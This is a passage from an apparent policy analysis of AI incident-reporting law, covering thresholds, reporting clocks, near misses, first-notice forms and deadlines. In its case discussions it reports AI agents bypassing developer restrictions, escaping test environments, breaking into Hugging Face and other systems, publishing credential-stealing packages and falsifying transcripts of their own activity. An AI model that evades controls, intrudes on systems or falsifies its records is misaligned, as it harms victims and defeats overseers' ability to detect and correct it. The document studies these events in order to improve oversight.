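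Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU for AI providers to report serious incidents. They count Article 73 as one of three such duties inside the EU, but they collected their data on 30 July 2026, three days before Article 73's start date and well before that of the high-risk rules it depends on. In practice, Article 55 may be the only one of the three that binds a developer today. If so, no AI-specific law in the twenty jurisdictions currently requires a model developer to report within a fixed number of days.

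South Korea's general AI law contains no channel for reporting serious incidents. However, voluntary guidelines for the financial sector ask companies to report immediately when an AI incident that could spread through the financial system has occurred or may occur. The EU's Code, by contrast, does not treat concern about a future incident as enough reason to report. A draft South Korean rule for operators of the most powerful systems was out for consultation when the survey was written.

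When a country relies on a reporting channel built for cyberattacks, financial crime or data breaches, even a severe AI failure may not have to be reported if it involves no data breach, outage or suspicious payment. Israel partly avoids this problem because its anti-money-laundering authority explicitly tells firms to report suspicions that arise through the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

Under all 27 provisions, the reporting party reports only on what it controls. No provision requires anyone to combine reports from different providers, so a fault shared by several companies' models could look like unrelated incidents.

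### How the rules handled the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Arnold and Llerena had expected this in July. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only under the category for deceptive models. They thought two of that category's conditions were arguably met, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and the test was not designed to provoke deception. They considered the third condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Some agents were later found to have falsified the transcripts of their own activity, which strengthens the case for deception but does not settle the question of catastrophic risk.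 Arnold and Llerena also make the broader and persuasive objection that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident meets such conditions without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the EU law's apparent success where California's failed was partly luck. The first problem they raise is that the AI Act defines a serious incident for AI systems, and lawmakers did not adapt the definition when they added rules for models. Of the harms it lists, only serious harm to property plausibly fits the break-in, and "property" appears to mean physical objects, so the Act, read literally, would not have required a report.

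The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models fill this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model" as serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch argue that this phrase covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which the model itself is the actor. The Code supports this reading, since it requires a report if a model's involvement led to a serious breach. Their reading seems better than one limited to attacks on models, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

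The other difficulty is that the Act generally covers models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the break-in. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, the day the recorded attack began. Bastians and Herbosch think that Sol's involvement is the more natural basis for the duty to report and that the duty then extended to the internal model. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

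An exemption for research adds to the uncertainty. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models before they reach the market, but testing in real-world conditions is not exempt (MLex, 2026). It is unclear whether the exemption covers a test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but did not.

Bastians and Herbosch point to two other incidents as signs of underreporting. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. This is limited evidence of how OpenAI reads the law, because the company may have judged the RubyGems incident not serious enough to report. But the AI Office could not assess that judgement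 if it never heard about the incident.

They suggest that the AI Office clarify that attacks by models count. They also suggest extending the duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, but are unsure whether the current Act would allow this.

The date of OpenAI's notice to the AI Office does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether it met the Code's five-day deadline. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests became public on 14 October, 12 weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role. The AI Office had held its enforcement powers only since 2 August, which explains some of the wait. But Article 55 sets no deadline for the AI Office to act on a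 report, whereas Article 73 gives national authorities seven days.

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. A complete set of incident reports would have answered the first question and much of the second. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation of an incident, so the Commission depends heavily on what the companies tell it.

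By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this approach because both companies' incidents happened during tests.

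## Choosing what must be reported and when the clock starts

The threshold and the start event look like separate decisions, but the threshold largely determines how early a clock can start. A company is not aware of a reportable incident until it has reasonable grounds to believe every fact that makes the incident reportable. Awareness therefore arrives with the last of those facts:

earliest awareness = the latest of (grounds for fact 1, grounds for fact 2, ...)

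In the earlier example, the invoice agent broke into a supplier's system at 02:00 on a Monday, and at 15:00 an engineer realised that it had used somebody else's password. The company might need until Thursday afternoon to rule out hidden instructions in an invoice, and the supplier might need three weeks to work out what the altered records cost it. With a 24-hour deadline from awareness, the first notice would then be due on Tuesday if the rule covers any unauthorised login by an agent, on Friday if it covers only uninstructed logins, and after more than three weeks if it requires a minimum financial loss.

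### What each start event rewards

| Start event | In the example | What it rewards | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monday 09:00 | Fast sorting of alerts | Monitor less, or make alerts rarer |
| Awareness | Monday 15:00 | Fast investigation, if a regulator can check the date | Leave logs unread, or keep engineers' findings from the people who file reports |
| Classification | Monday 18:00 | Careful grading | Postpone the decision |
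| Established causal link | Thursday afternoon | Accurate reports | Keep investigating |

Detection is the earliest of the four starting points and the easiest to prove, because an alert has a timestamp. But most alerts are false, and a company with sensitive monitoring would start the clock far more often than a company with none. A detection rule also has to cover warnings from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If only the company's own alerts counted, a phone call from the supplier would not start the clock.

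Starting the clock when the company becomes aware of an incident gives it time to read the logs, but the company has some control over what it knows. An engineer who suspects a serious incident can delay writing it down, and a manager can delay asking about it.

Starting the clock at classification suits thresholds that require some arithmetic, and classification leaves a dated record. That record shows when the company decided, but not whether it should have decided sooner. A delay in classifying can also be innocent, for example if the people who classify incidents don't work at weekends.

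If the clock starts only once a causal link is established, first notices will be the most accurate but also the latest. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Under a rule that requires an established cause, that delay might have been lawful. The wait could be very long with AI agents, since a company may know within hours what an agent did but never find out why. The EU's Article 73 reduces this problem by accepting a reasonable likelihood of a causal link.

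For most AI incidents, starting the clock when the company becomes aware of the incident looks like the least bad choice. By then the company has something to report, and the report can still be useful. But this rule needs support from others, because on its own it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents.

### Backstops

A backstop is a second time limit that runs from an earlier event and applies if the main clock starts late. DORA, the EU's law for financial firms, pairs a short limit from classification with a longer one from awareness:

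first notice due = the earlier of (classification + 4 hours, awareness + 24 hours)

The exception for late classification undoes much of this. A bank that classifies an incident as major 23 hours after becoming aware of it has one hour left to report it. If the bank classifies it at hour 25 instead, it has until hour 29, so a two-hour delay in classification extends the reporting deadline by five hours.

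The exception is reasonable because a firm may honestly judge an incident minor on the first day and learn on the third that it was not. A drafter could allow for this and keep the limit by requiring a notice at hour 24 for any incident that the firm has not yet ruled out. Some of those notices would prove unnecessary, so firms would need an easy way to withdraw them. DORA already lets firms reclassify a reported incident as non-major.

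If the clock starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, it never starts for a company that never does. Some rules therefore also start the clock when an organisation should have known, an approach Ireland's data protection authority took with Twitter. The US privacy rules for health records explicitly treat a breach as discovered on the first day that anyone in the workforce, other than the person who committed it, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence.

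AI makes it harder to decide who has to know about an incident before the company counts as aware of it. Suppose the 09:00 alert had come from an AI monitor and had described exactly what the invoice agent was doing. If the company counts as aware at that moment, awareness is the same as detection. If it counts as aware only once a human reads the alert, it can gain time by leaving alerts unread, as Knight Capital's staff did with the router emails. A compromise is to treat the company as aware of the contents of any high-severity alert after, say, 12 hours. In the example, that limit would fall at 21:00 on Monday and make no difference because the engineer had read the log by then, but it would matter for an alert that arrived on a Friday night.

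Companies could respond by grading their alerts lower. Some incidents also trigger no alert, as when Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It is hard to say whether Anthropic should have known about the tip, because there is no settled standard for how often developers should search their logs, and a regulator would have to judge that in hindsight. A rule that set a search interval would be more predictable. For example, it could require developers to review every test run with live internet access within 14 days, and treat them as aware of anything the review would have shown, even if they skipped it. Anthropic would then have been considered aware by 1 August, 58 days before it found the tip.

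### Harm, potential harm and breaches of control

A threshold based on actual harm, such as a death, produces few reports, and it is easy to agree afterwards on whether it was met. But the reports come late, and the company that runs the system often struggles to see the harm. A developer can see in its logs that a user got detailed help with a pathogen, but not what the user did next. The police might discover what the user did without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

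Thresholds based on potential harm lead to earlier reports, but they require a forecast, and the company making it would usually prefer not to report. California's condition that a deceptive model must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is one such threshold, and reasonable people can argue for weeks about whether a model meets it. A drafter can avoid much of this argument by listing dangerous events, such as the copying of a model's weights, instead of describing a level of danger. People can then establish whether the event happened without having to agree on how dangerous it is.

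A breach of control is easier to establish early, because most of the evidence is in the company's own logs. The company knew by 15:00 on Monday that its agent had used a password without permission, whatever the effect on the supplier. A threshold based on breaches of control also covers the break-ins of 2026, which mostly fell outside the harm-based laws.

The first of two difficulties is that some uninstructed actions are trivial. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an AI agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. No authority needs to hear about that within 72 hours. The federal guidelines on control incidents use the word "significant" to exclude such cases, but each company has to interpret the word for itself.

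The other difficulty is that the operator usually sets the limits. A company that lets its agents use any password they find has no breach to report when they use one. A reporting rule should therefore include a minimum list of limits that apply regardless of the operator's policy. The list should include bans on accessing another organisation's systems without that organisation's permission and on interfering with monitoring.

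### DORA's numerical criteria

Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) contains the most developed numerical test, which determines when a financial firm must classify an incident as major under DORA. The first of its seven criteria is whether the incident affects critical services. If it does not, the incident is not major, regardless of its other effects.

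| Criterion | A firm meets it if |
|---|---|
| Critical services | The incident affects systems that support critical or important functions, or financial services that need authorisation or are under supervision; or it involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems |
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | It affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 of them; more than 30% of the relevant financial counterparts; more than 10% of the average daily number or value of transactions; or any client or counterpart that matters especially to the firm's business or to the market |
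| Reputation | The media cover it; different clients complain repeatedly; the firm can't, or probably can't, meet regulatory requirements; or it loses, or will probably lose, enough clients to hurt its business |
| Duration and downtime | It lasts more than 24 hours, or a service that supports critical or important functions is down for more than 2 hours |
| Geographical spread | It has an impact in at least two EU countries |
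| Data losses | Damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data harms the firm's business objectives or its compliance with regulation; or malicious, unauthorised access may lead to data losses |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses exceed €100,000, or probably will |

An incident that passes the gate is major if it involves malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses, or if it meets at least two of the other six criteria.

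Suppose a bank's AI fraud filter wrongly blocks card payments for 90 minutes for 12% of the service's clients, all in France. The incident passes the gate and meets the criterion for clients. It is major only if it also meets another criterion, as it would if the filter blocked payments in Belgium too or a newspaper wrote about the failure. A newspaper article does not make the failure worse, but the bank can confirm within minutes that one has been published. Many of the other criteria are similarly easy to check, which matters when staff have to apply them at night.

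Even so, many entries in the first year's reports list zero costs, which suggests that firms often don't know their costs when they fill in the form. The criteria for clients allow estimates when the true figure isn't available, but an AI developer would often have no basis for one, since it may not know how many people use the products its customers have built on its model. Criteria based on percentages of clients therefore suit companies that deploy AI better than those that develop it.

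The word "malicious" would also cause trouble, so an AI rule that borrows this criterion should drop it. If the invoice agent had broken into a bank, the bank would at first have seen an ordinary intruder and probably classified the incident as major. Once it learned that the intruder was an AI agent acting without anyone's instructions, the bank could argue that there was no malice and withdraw the classification.

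DORA also requires firms to treat small incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months, and would be major when combined. Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the smallest are exempt. The AI laws in force contain nothing quite like this.

### Eight criteria and ten real cases

How a threshold performs on real events is a separate question from how it reads. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, studied a later decision than the first report, namely when an incident needs a response from more than one country. But they faced the same design choices as the author of a reporting threshold. They took 27 candidate criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other industries and kept eight:

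- whether AI was among the causes
- whether the incident falls in an excluded field, such as military use
- whether it is so dangerous that it needs immediate escalation
- whether it belongs to a pattern of related incidents
- what kind of harm it did, and how severe
- whether it can spread across borders
- whether the harm is irreversible
- whether it was a near miss or a warning of a hazard

They arranged these in a flowchart that leads to escalation, an alert offering information or support, or no action. They then ran ten documented cases through it and varied the facts to see when the outcome would change.

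| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group uses Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok create sexualised images of people without consent, including minors, at up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Chatbot users at several providers show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
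| Russian military intelligence funds a network of AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A linked network of more than 280 websites seeds AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, an AI agent platform, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police break up an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI is unconfirmed | No action |
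| The Israeli army reportedly uses AI to identify targets | No action |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | No action |

The framework excludes the shooting because AI did not help cause it and was only a channel through which somebody might have noticed the danger. That is consistent with most definitions of an AI incident, but it is uncomfortable because a very urgent warning from a developer might fall outside an AI reporting rule. A separate duty to warn the police would have to cover it.

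Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four features of current rules. The first is the requirement of confirmed harm. A developer that loses the weights of a dangerous model knows about the theft at once but may never learn what the thieves did with it. They propose immediate triggers for a few events of this sort:

- theft of the weights of a model that would be seriously dangerous without its safeguards
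- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- an AI system that has evaded its developer's control

Second, most rules assess incidents one at a time. Thousands of Grok images an hour justified an international response, though no single image would have. The suggested remedy resembles DORA's rule on recurring incidents but is broader. It would group small incidents that share a technical cause (such as a model or dataset), a setting or an adversary, or that involve similar behaviour across different models. Grouping incidents across companies requires shared data. In the Russian cases, even shared data would not have revealed the campaign, because no developer's systems showed any sign of it. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found it.

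The third feature is legal language that nobody can apply under pressure. They give the example of the AI Act's category of infringements of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". They want regulators to agree on measurable criteria beforehand and test them in exercises. Such criteria help only where a suitable scale exists, though. They found existing severity scales weak on psychological harm and manipulation, and the scales don't adjust for especially vulnerable victims, such as children.

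Ten cases are too few to estimate how often a rule would miss something, and the study has no independent standard for what the flowchart should catch, because the people who designed it also made that judgment. The cases also predate the break-ins of summer 2026. Still, the first two faults are clear from the text of the current laws, and one real example of each is enough to show that they matter.

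### Harms that never start

The remaining fault is that some harms involve no event to report. Gomez and colleagues used figures disclosed by OpenAI to put the number of ChatGPT users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts at about 500,000 a week. Nothing happened on a particular day that would start the reporting clock.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the epidemiological term "endemic" for such cases. It divides the course of a type of AI harm into six phases, from no known cases to rare and under control. In the "endemic and unmitigated" phase, the rate of incidents has settled at a high level and nothing has brought it down.

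For these harms, Gomez and colleagues propose "tolerance-based monitoring". Regulators and developers would first agree on categories of harm. Developers would then measure each category continuously, instead of publishing occasional snapshots as they do now. They would report when a rate jumps above its baseline, rises for a sustained period or crosses a fixed limit.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users a week and a classifier flags 5,000 of them for signs of delusion. If the cases are independent, chance alone typically moves that weekly count by about 70 either way (the square root of 5,000). A rise to 5,500 is about seven times that variation and almost certainly real. The rule might require a report when the rate is at least 10% above the baseline for two weeks running, with the clock starting at the end of the second week. A service with 10,000 users would have five flagged cases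 in a normal week, so a week with eight would mean very little. Small companies would have to pool their data or wait much longer to detect a similar rise.

The fixed limit matters as much as the jump. If 5,000 people a week is already too many, a rule triggered only by increases would never require a report as long as the number held steady. If regulators don't decide what level is tolerable, each developer will decide for itself.

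Abraham and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents can rise because a system has become more dangerous, because more people use it or because more people report problems. Dividing the count by usage corrects for the second cause. Updating the classifier would also change the count abruptly. Public databases are too slow to help. In the 75 self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues examined, the average delay before a report was 170 days. They concluded that statistical models could inform a judgement about the phase but that human experts had to make it. Their models used press reports, and a developer's own data should be better, but somebody would still need to check an automatic trigger.

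### False alarms and a two-level threshold

An early start event and a broad threshold both mean more reports, and most of the extra ones may be false. Suppose a company's monitoring produces 1,000 alerts a month, of which 10 concern reportable incidents. An automated screen catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the company reports everything that the screen flags, the share of real reports is

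(10 × 0.9) ÷ (10 × 0.9 + 990 × 0.05) = 9 ÷ 58.5 ≈ 15%

About 9 of the 58 reports a month are real, and the screen misses one incident. Most of the reports are false alarms, even though the screen flags only 5% of harmless alerts, because there are 99 times as many harmless alerts as reportable ones. If only one alert in a thousand were reportable, fewer than 2% of the reports would be real.

A two-level threshold separates suspicion from urgency. The screen's flags form the lower level. An engineer reads each of those logs within a few hours, and only the cases that look real go to the authority as urgent notices. The rest go into a monthly summary. Suppose the engineer passes 95% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones:

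| Average per month | Reportable | Not reportable | Total | Share reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |
| One level: everything the screen flags | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 | 15% |
| Two levels: urgent notices | 8.55 | 4.95 | 13.5 | 63% |
| Two levels: monthly summary | 0.45 | 44.55 | 45 | 1% |

The authority now gets 13 or 14 urgent notices a month instead of 58, and most of them report real incidents. But about once every two months, a real incident reaches the authority late, in a summary. The engineer spends half an hour on each log, or about 29 hours a month, compared with 500 hours to read every alert. Anthropic used the same principle in its second search of its records for break-ins, with Claude doing the engineer's job.

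The second check helps only if it draws on better evidence than the screen had, because an engineer who sees the same three lines of log will tend to make the same mistakes. The numbers here are invented. The real ones would depend on the monitoring system, and drafters would do well to ask developers for them before setting a threshold. The authority also has to sort the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's SB 53, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices the state makes at the start of implementation.

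### Should near misses count?

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI, a research organisation, makes seven recommendations on reporting regimes, the first of which concerns near misses. The second is to extend reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where most of the 2026 break-ins began. The third is for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The others concern tracing agents to their operators, preserving data, protecting companies that report early and candidly, and making sure that fixes happen and other developers learn from them.

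GovAI's main evidence is that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies that the agents had breached and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting. Gomez and colleagues cite aviation, chemical plants and banking as precedents for near-miss reporting, but found no binding AI framework that requires it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) now assesses national reporting systems partly on whether they explicitly cover near misses.

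The break-in at Hugging Face is a stronger argument for reporting near misses than any precedent. Before it happened, the agents took over OpenAI's software store, and responders opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July. A harm-based rule would have treated that takeover as a near miss at most. If it had been reportable within 72 hours, the notice would have been due on the evening of 8 July, more than six hours before the first recorded action of the attack on Hugging Face. An authority might still have missed the takeover's significance, as OpenAI's own responders did.

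Requiring developers to report near misses could bury the urgent reports if near misses outnumber harmful events by anything like the ratios in medicine. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels are generally better suited to finding and analysing precursors and lower-risk events. A mandatory rule could also discourage the testing that produces near misses. A developer that deliberately provokes its models to misbehave may see thousands of failed break-ins a month, and these are evidence that the testing works.

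An authority can be overloaded by false reports or by valid ones that could wait. In the earlier example, suppose 100 of the 990 non-reportable alerts were near misses, and a new rule made them reportable. With the same error rates, the screen would flag 99 reportable events and about 44 others. The share of valid reports would rise from 15% to 69%, but the total number of reports would rise from 58 to about 143, and only nine would concern an incident that had actually happened. Most of the others would be valid reports of near misses, which are less urgent.

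That supports giving near misses a slower deadline, but it doesn't show that reporting them should be voluntary. Voluntary reporting has worked very well for pilots but poorly for US railroads. Anthropic reported its models' visa applications to the government without a clear duty to do so, but nobody can tell how many similar events other developers have left unreported. Bloomberg Government quotes a proposal to make reporting mandatory for deaths, infrastructure disruption and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. Under that proposal, OpenAI would not have had to report the events of 5 July.

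It would be better to separate near misses that a rule can list from those it can only describe in general terms. An engineer can recognise that an agent has taken administrator rights nobody gave it, or has got out of a closed test environment, without predicting the consequences. Those events could go in the urgent level even if no harm has followed. Other near misses outside deliberate stress tests could go in the monthly summary, and a voluntary channel could take anything else that seems worth reporting.

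## Designing the first notice

Once the clock is running, somebody at the company has to write to the authority while most of the facts are still missing. Sidhu and colleagues propose five principles for AI incident reports, and they suit the first notice well:

- Iterative: the reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the authority gives the incident a number that links them.
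- Pragmatic: the initial report asks only for what a reporter can reasonably provide at that point.
- Epistemically transparent: the reporter marks answers as known, estimated or unknown.
- Unambiguous: the questions are precise and suggest what to consider, such as the data, the model or the way people used the system.
- Analysable: the authority can export the reports in a machine-readable format, so that people can sort and compare them.

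### A form with seven questions

The template that Sidhu and colleagues built on these principles is too long for a first notice, partly because it also serves for follow-up reports. It appears to make 17 fields compulsory, including the model's version and the suspected contributing factors, but leaves the reporter's contact details optional. A first notice should instead require contact details and leave details such as the version optional, since an authority that can phone the reporter can ask for them.

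Seven questions are enough for the first notice. Suppose the company with the invoice agent had phoned the supplier and then sent its first notice at 16:00 on Monday, an hour after the engineer read the log.

| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Invoice-matching agent, with the name of the model it runs on | Known |
| When did it happen? | Began Monday 02:00; first alert 09:00 | Start estimated, because nobody has read the logs from earlier nights; alert known |
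| What did people or monitors observe? | The agent logged in to a supplier's system with a password from a shared folder and changed records there | Known |
| Who may be affected? | The supplier; the owners of about 11 other passwords in the folder; other companies that run the same agent | Supplier known; password owners estimated; other companies unknown |
| Is it continuing? | The agent has been off since 15:30, but the supplier may be working from altered records, and the same agent may do this elsewhere tonight | Shutdown known; the rest unknown |
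| What has the company done? | Shut down the agent, saved its logs, phoned the supplier at 15:45 | Known |
| Whom can the authority call? | The incident manager, on a number that somebody answers all night | Known |

The template by Sidhu and colleagues has boxes for "known", "estimated" and "unknown" only next to dates and quantities. In the notice proposed here, every answer has one of these statuses, and an answer with several parts can have more than one. This matters most for the question about who may be affected, where the company is sure of one name but doesn't know how many others there are.

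The form doesn't ask for the cause, because the company may have to withdraw an early explanation, as UnitedHealth had to when it blamed a state-backed group. Sidhu and colleagues think an initial report can reasonably ask for suspected causes, and the European Commission's template asks for a likely one. A suspected cause can help other companies. If the engineer thinks hidden text in one sender's invoices misled the agent, those companies can block that sender. But the company can describe the odd invoice under what it observed, without committing to an explanation.

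The first notice needs a separate line for whether the incident is continuing. Sidhu and colleagues ask for an end date, which they define as the date the system returned to normal. If a reporter marks that date as unknown, the incident may still be going on, or it may have stopped at an unrecorded time. The harm can also continue after the system stops contributing to it, as when a supplier keeps sending bills based on altered records.

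The question about what people observed could offer tick boxes, so that an authority can count and compare cases. NSA (2026) lists three kinds of harm or disruption from control incidents: unsanctioned network activity, moving data where it should not go, and exploiting weaknesses to get into a system. The guidelines it wrote with NIST and CISA mention others, such as unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and control of physical equipment. A drafter should add a box for the use of somebody else's password. The invoice agent exploited no technical weakness, so an engineer in a hurry might not recognise its login as a "system compromise".

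Incident forms tend to get longer over time. CISA plans to replace its current form with a revised set of questions, partly to make the data more useful for analysis. That is a sensible aim for a database, but analysts can wait for the follow-up reports, so any question that nobody needs answered on the first day should go in those reports.

### When to send it

A company that suspects an incident could send the notice immediately or check for another hour first. It should send the notice when the preventable harm expected from waiting another hour exceeds the value of what it would learn in that hour.

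The value of waiting is smaller than it looks. The company can go on investigating after it has sent the notice, and it can correct the notice later. Waiting mainly helps it avoid a false alarm. In symbols, it should send the notice when

p × r × s > (1 − p) × d × c

where

- p is the probability that the incident is real
- r is the harm expected in the next hour if it is real
- s is the share of that harm that a notice sent now would prevent
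- d is the chance that an hour's checking would expose a false alarm
- c is the cost of a false notice to everyone who has to deal with it

Suppose a company is 60% sure that one of its agents is breaking into other companies. The agent seems to have entered eight so far, and the number doubles every three hours, so it will enter about two more in the next hour. Each break-in costs the victim $50,000. In a second case, the agent is already off, but there is still a 1% chance per hour that somebody else will use a password it exposed, which would also cost $50,000. In both cases, a notice would prevent a quarter of the harm, an hour of checking would expose half of all false alarms, and a false notice costs $20,000.

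| | Spreading | Contained |
|---|---|---|
| Harm expected in the next hour, if the incident is real | $100,000 | $500 |
| Preventable harm, at 60% certainty | $15,000 | $75 |
| Value of an hour's checking, at 60% certainty | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| What to do | Send now | Keep checking |
| Certainty at which sending becomes better | 29% | 99% |

The last row comes from solving the inequality for p, which gives d × c ÷ (r × s + d × c). For the spreading incident, the company should send the notice even if it thinks the alarm is probably false. For the contained one, it should keep checking until it is almost certain the alarm is real. If each further hour of checking exposes half of the remaining false alarms, and no check shows this alarm to be false, reaching that certainty takes six hours.

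The numbers are invented, and no engineer will estimate five quantities during an incident. In practice, the timing depends mostly on whether anyone outside the company could still prevent harm by acting now. If so, the company should send the notice at once.

When estimating the harm expected in "the next hour", the company should count all the harm that an hour's delay would make impossible to prevent, whenever that harm occurs. At 16:00 on Monday, none of the other companies was running its invoice agent, so no harm was expected by 17:00, and a literal reading of the rule would have had the company wait until shortly before 02:00. But if the authority's staff go home at 18:00, a notice that arrives at 18:30 will warn nobody that night.

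A company that follows its own interests will wait too long, because it bears much of the burden of a false notice but little of the harm to others. If it counts only a tenth of the harm in the spreading case, it will wait until it is 80% sure, when 29% would have been enough. A legal deadline is useful mainly because it limits this delay.

Some AI failures do most of their harm before anyone could apply the rule, as Knight Capital's trades did. Microsoft points out that a gap in a safety classifier, the software that screens a model's output, lets through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first one.

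### One hour, 24 hours, 72 hours or 15 days

The invoice agent case shows roughly what a company gains from a longer deadline. The times below are counted from 15:00 on Monday, when the company became aware of the incident.

| Deadline | What the company knows by then | What it still does not know | What the notice can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (Monday 16:00) | What the agent did that night, and that it is off | Whether it did the same on earlier nights; which records are wrong | Warn other companies before Tuesday's 02:00 run |
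| 24 hours (Tuesday 15:00) | Which records the agent changed, and on which nights | Whether somebody hid instructions in an invoice | Warn them before Wednesday's run |
| 72 hours (Thursday 15:00) | Probably whether the agent acted uninstructed | Why it used the password | Let the authority decide what kind of incident it was |
| 15 days (Tuesday, two weeks later) | Whether a fix works in tests | What the incident cost the supplier | Help others learn from it |

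The company learns a lot between the first hour and the third day, but little of it changes what the other companies should do, which is to switch the agent off or remove its access to passwords. They could have done that on Monday evening. By the end of a 15-day deadline, they would have run the same agent on 15 more nights. Even then, the notice would omit the supplier's losses, which take three weeks to work out.

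That seems to favour a one-hour deadline, which China already sets for critical infrastructure, but the people who understand the incident spend the first hour stopping it. In the example, the engineer needed half an hour to shut the agent down. A fixed 24-hour limit, with a duty to report sooner if others are in danger, does not force a company to report in that first hour if its incident threatens nobody else.

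Lawmakers can also scale the deadline by severity, from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the least severe. California's SB 53 covers this range in two steps. Scaling the deadline means companies don't have to rush reports that nobody needs quickly. However, severity is one of the last things a company learns about an incident. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that existing incident response methods don't work well for AI systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe. A company may then fail to grasp how far an incident reaches, and may shut down far more than it needed to. A company that can't tell how far an incident reaches also can't reliably choose its own deadline.

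It is easier to scale by the answer to "Is it continuing?", which a company can usually give on the first day. A workable version might be:

- 24 hours if the incident is continuing, is spreading or could soon happen again elsewhere, or if the company can't yet say
- 72 hours if the company has contained it, but it did serious harm or an agent broke one of the limits listed in the rule
- 15 days if the company has contained it and it did little harm

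The invoice agent falls under the 24-hour limit because other companies run it too. The word "contained" is the weak point, because a company that wants more time has a reason to claim containment early. A company can also be wrong in good faith, as OpenAI was when it first thought it had shut down all the models behind the break-in at Hugging Face. A company should therefore get the longer deadline only if it can mark containment as "known" and say how it checked.

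### Warning the affected parties

The supplier needs different information than the authority does, and needs it sooner. It needs to know which account the agent used and when, what to change, and whom to call, but not whether the event counts as a control incident.

NIST, NSA and CISA rightly treat coordination with affected parties as a separate practice, but Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidelines leave victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is fair, at least on timing. Without a binding deadline, the company that ran the agent decides when to tell victims. The guidelines' recommended channel for outside reports helps only victims who know which company to contact, and Hugging Face did not know that when it disclosed its break-in.

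The timing rule also gives a different answer for a warning to a supplier than for a report to an authority. A false warning costs the supplier perhaps $500, for an hour spent changing a password and looking through records. With that figure in place of $20,000, the company in the contained case should send the warning once it is 67% sure, which takes one hour of checking. The supplier should hear five hours before the authority does. A false public announcement can cost far more, because it can move share prices and frighten customers. If it costs $200,000, the company should be 80% sure before making an announcement, even while the incident is spreading.

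A rule could require a company to warn others as soon as it has reasonable grounds to believe its agent has entered their systems or data without permission. This duty should apply even when the incident falls below the threshold for reporting to the authority, because a break-in too small to interest a regulator may still seriously harm the people or businesses affected.

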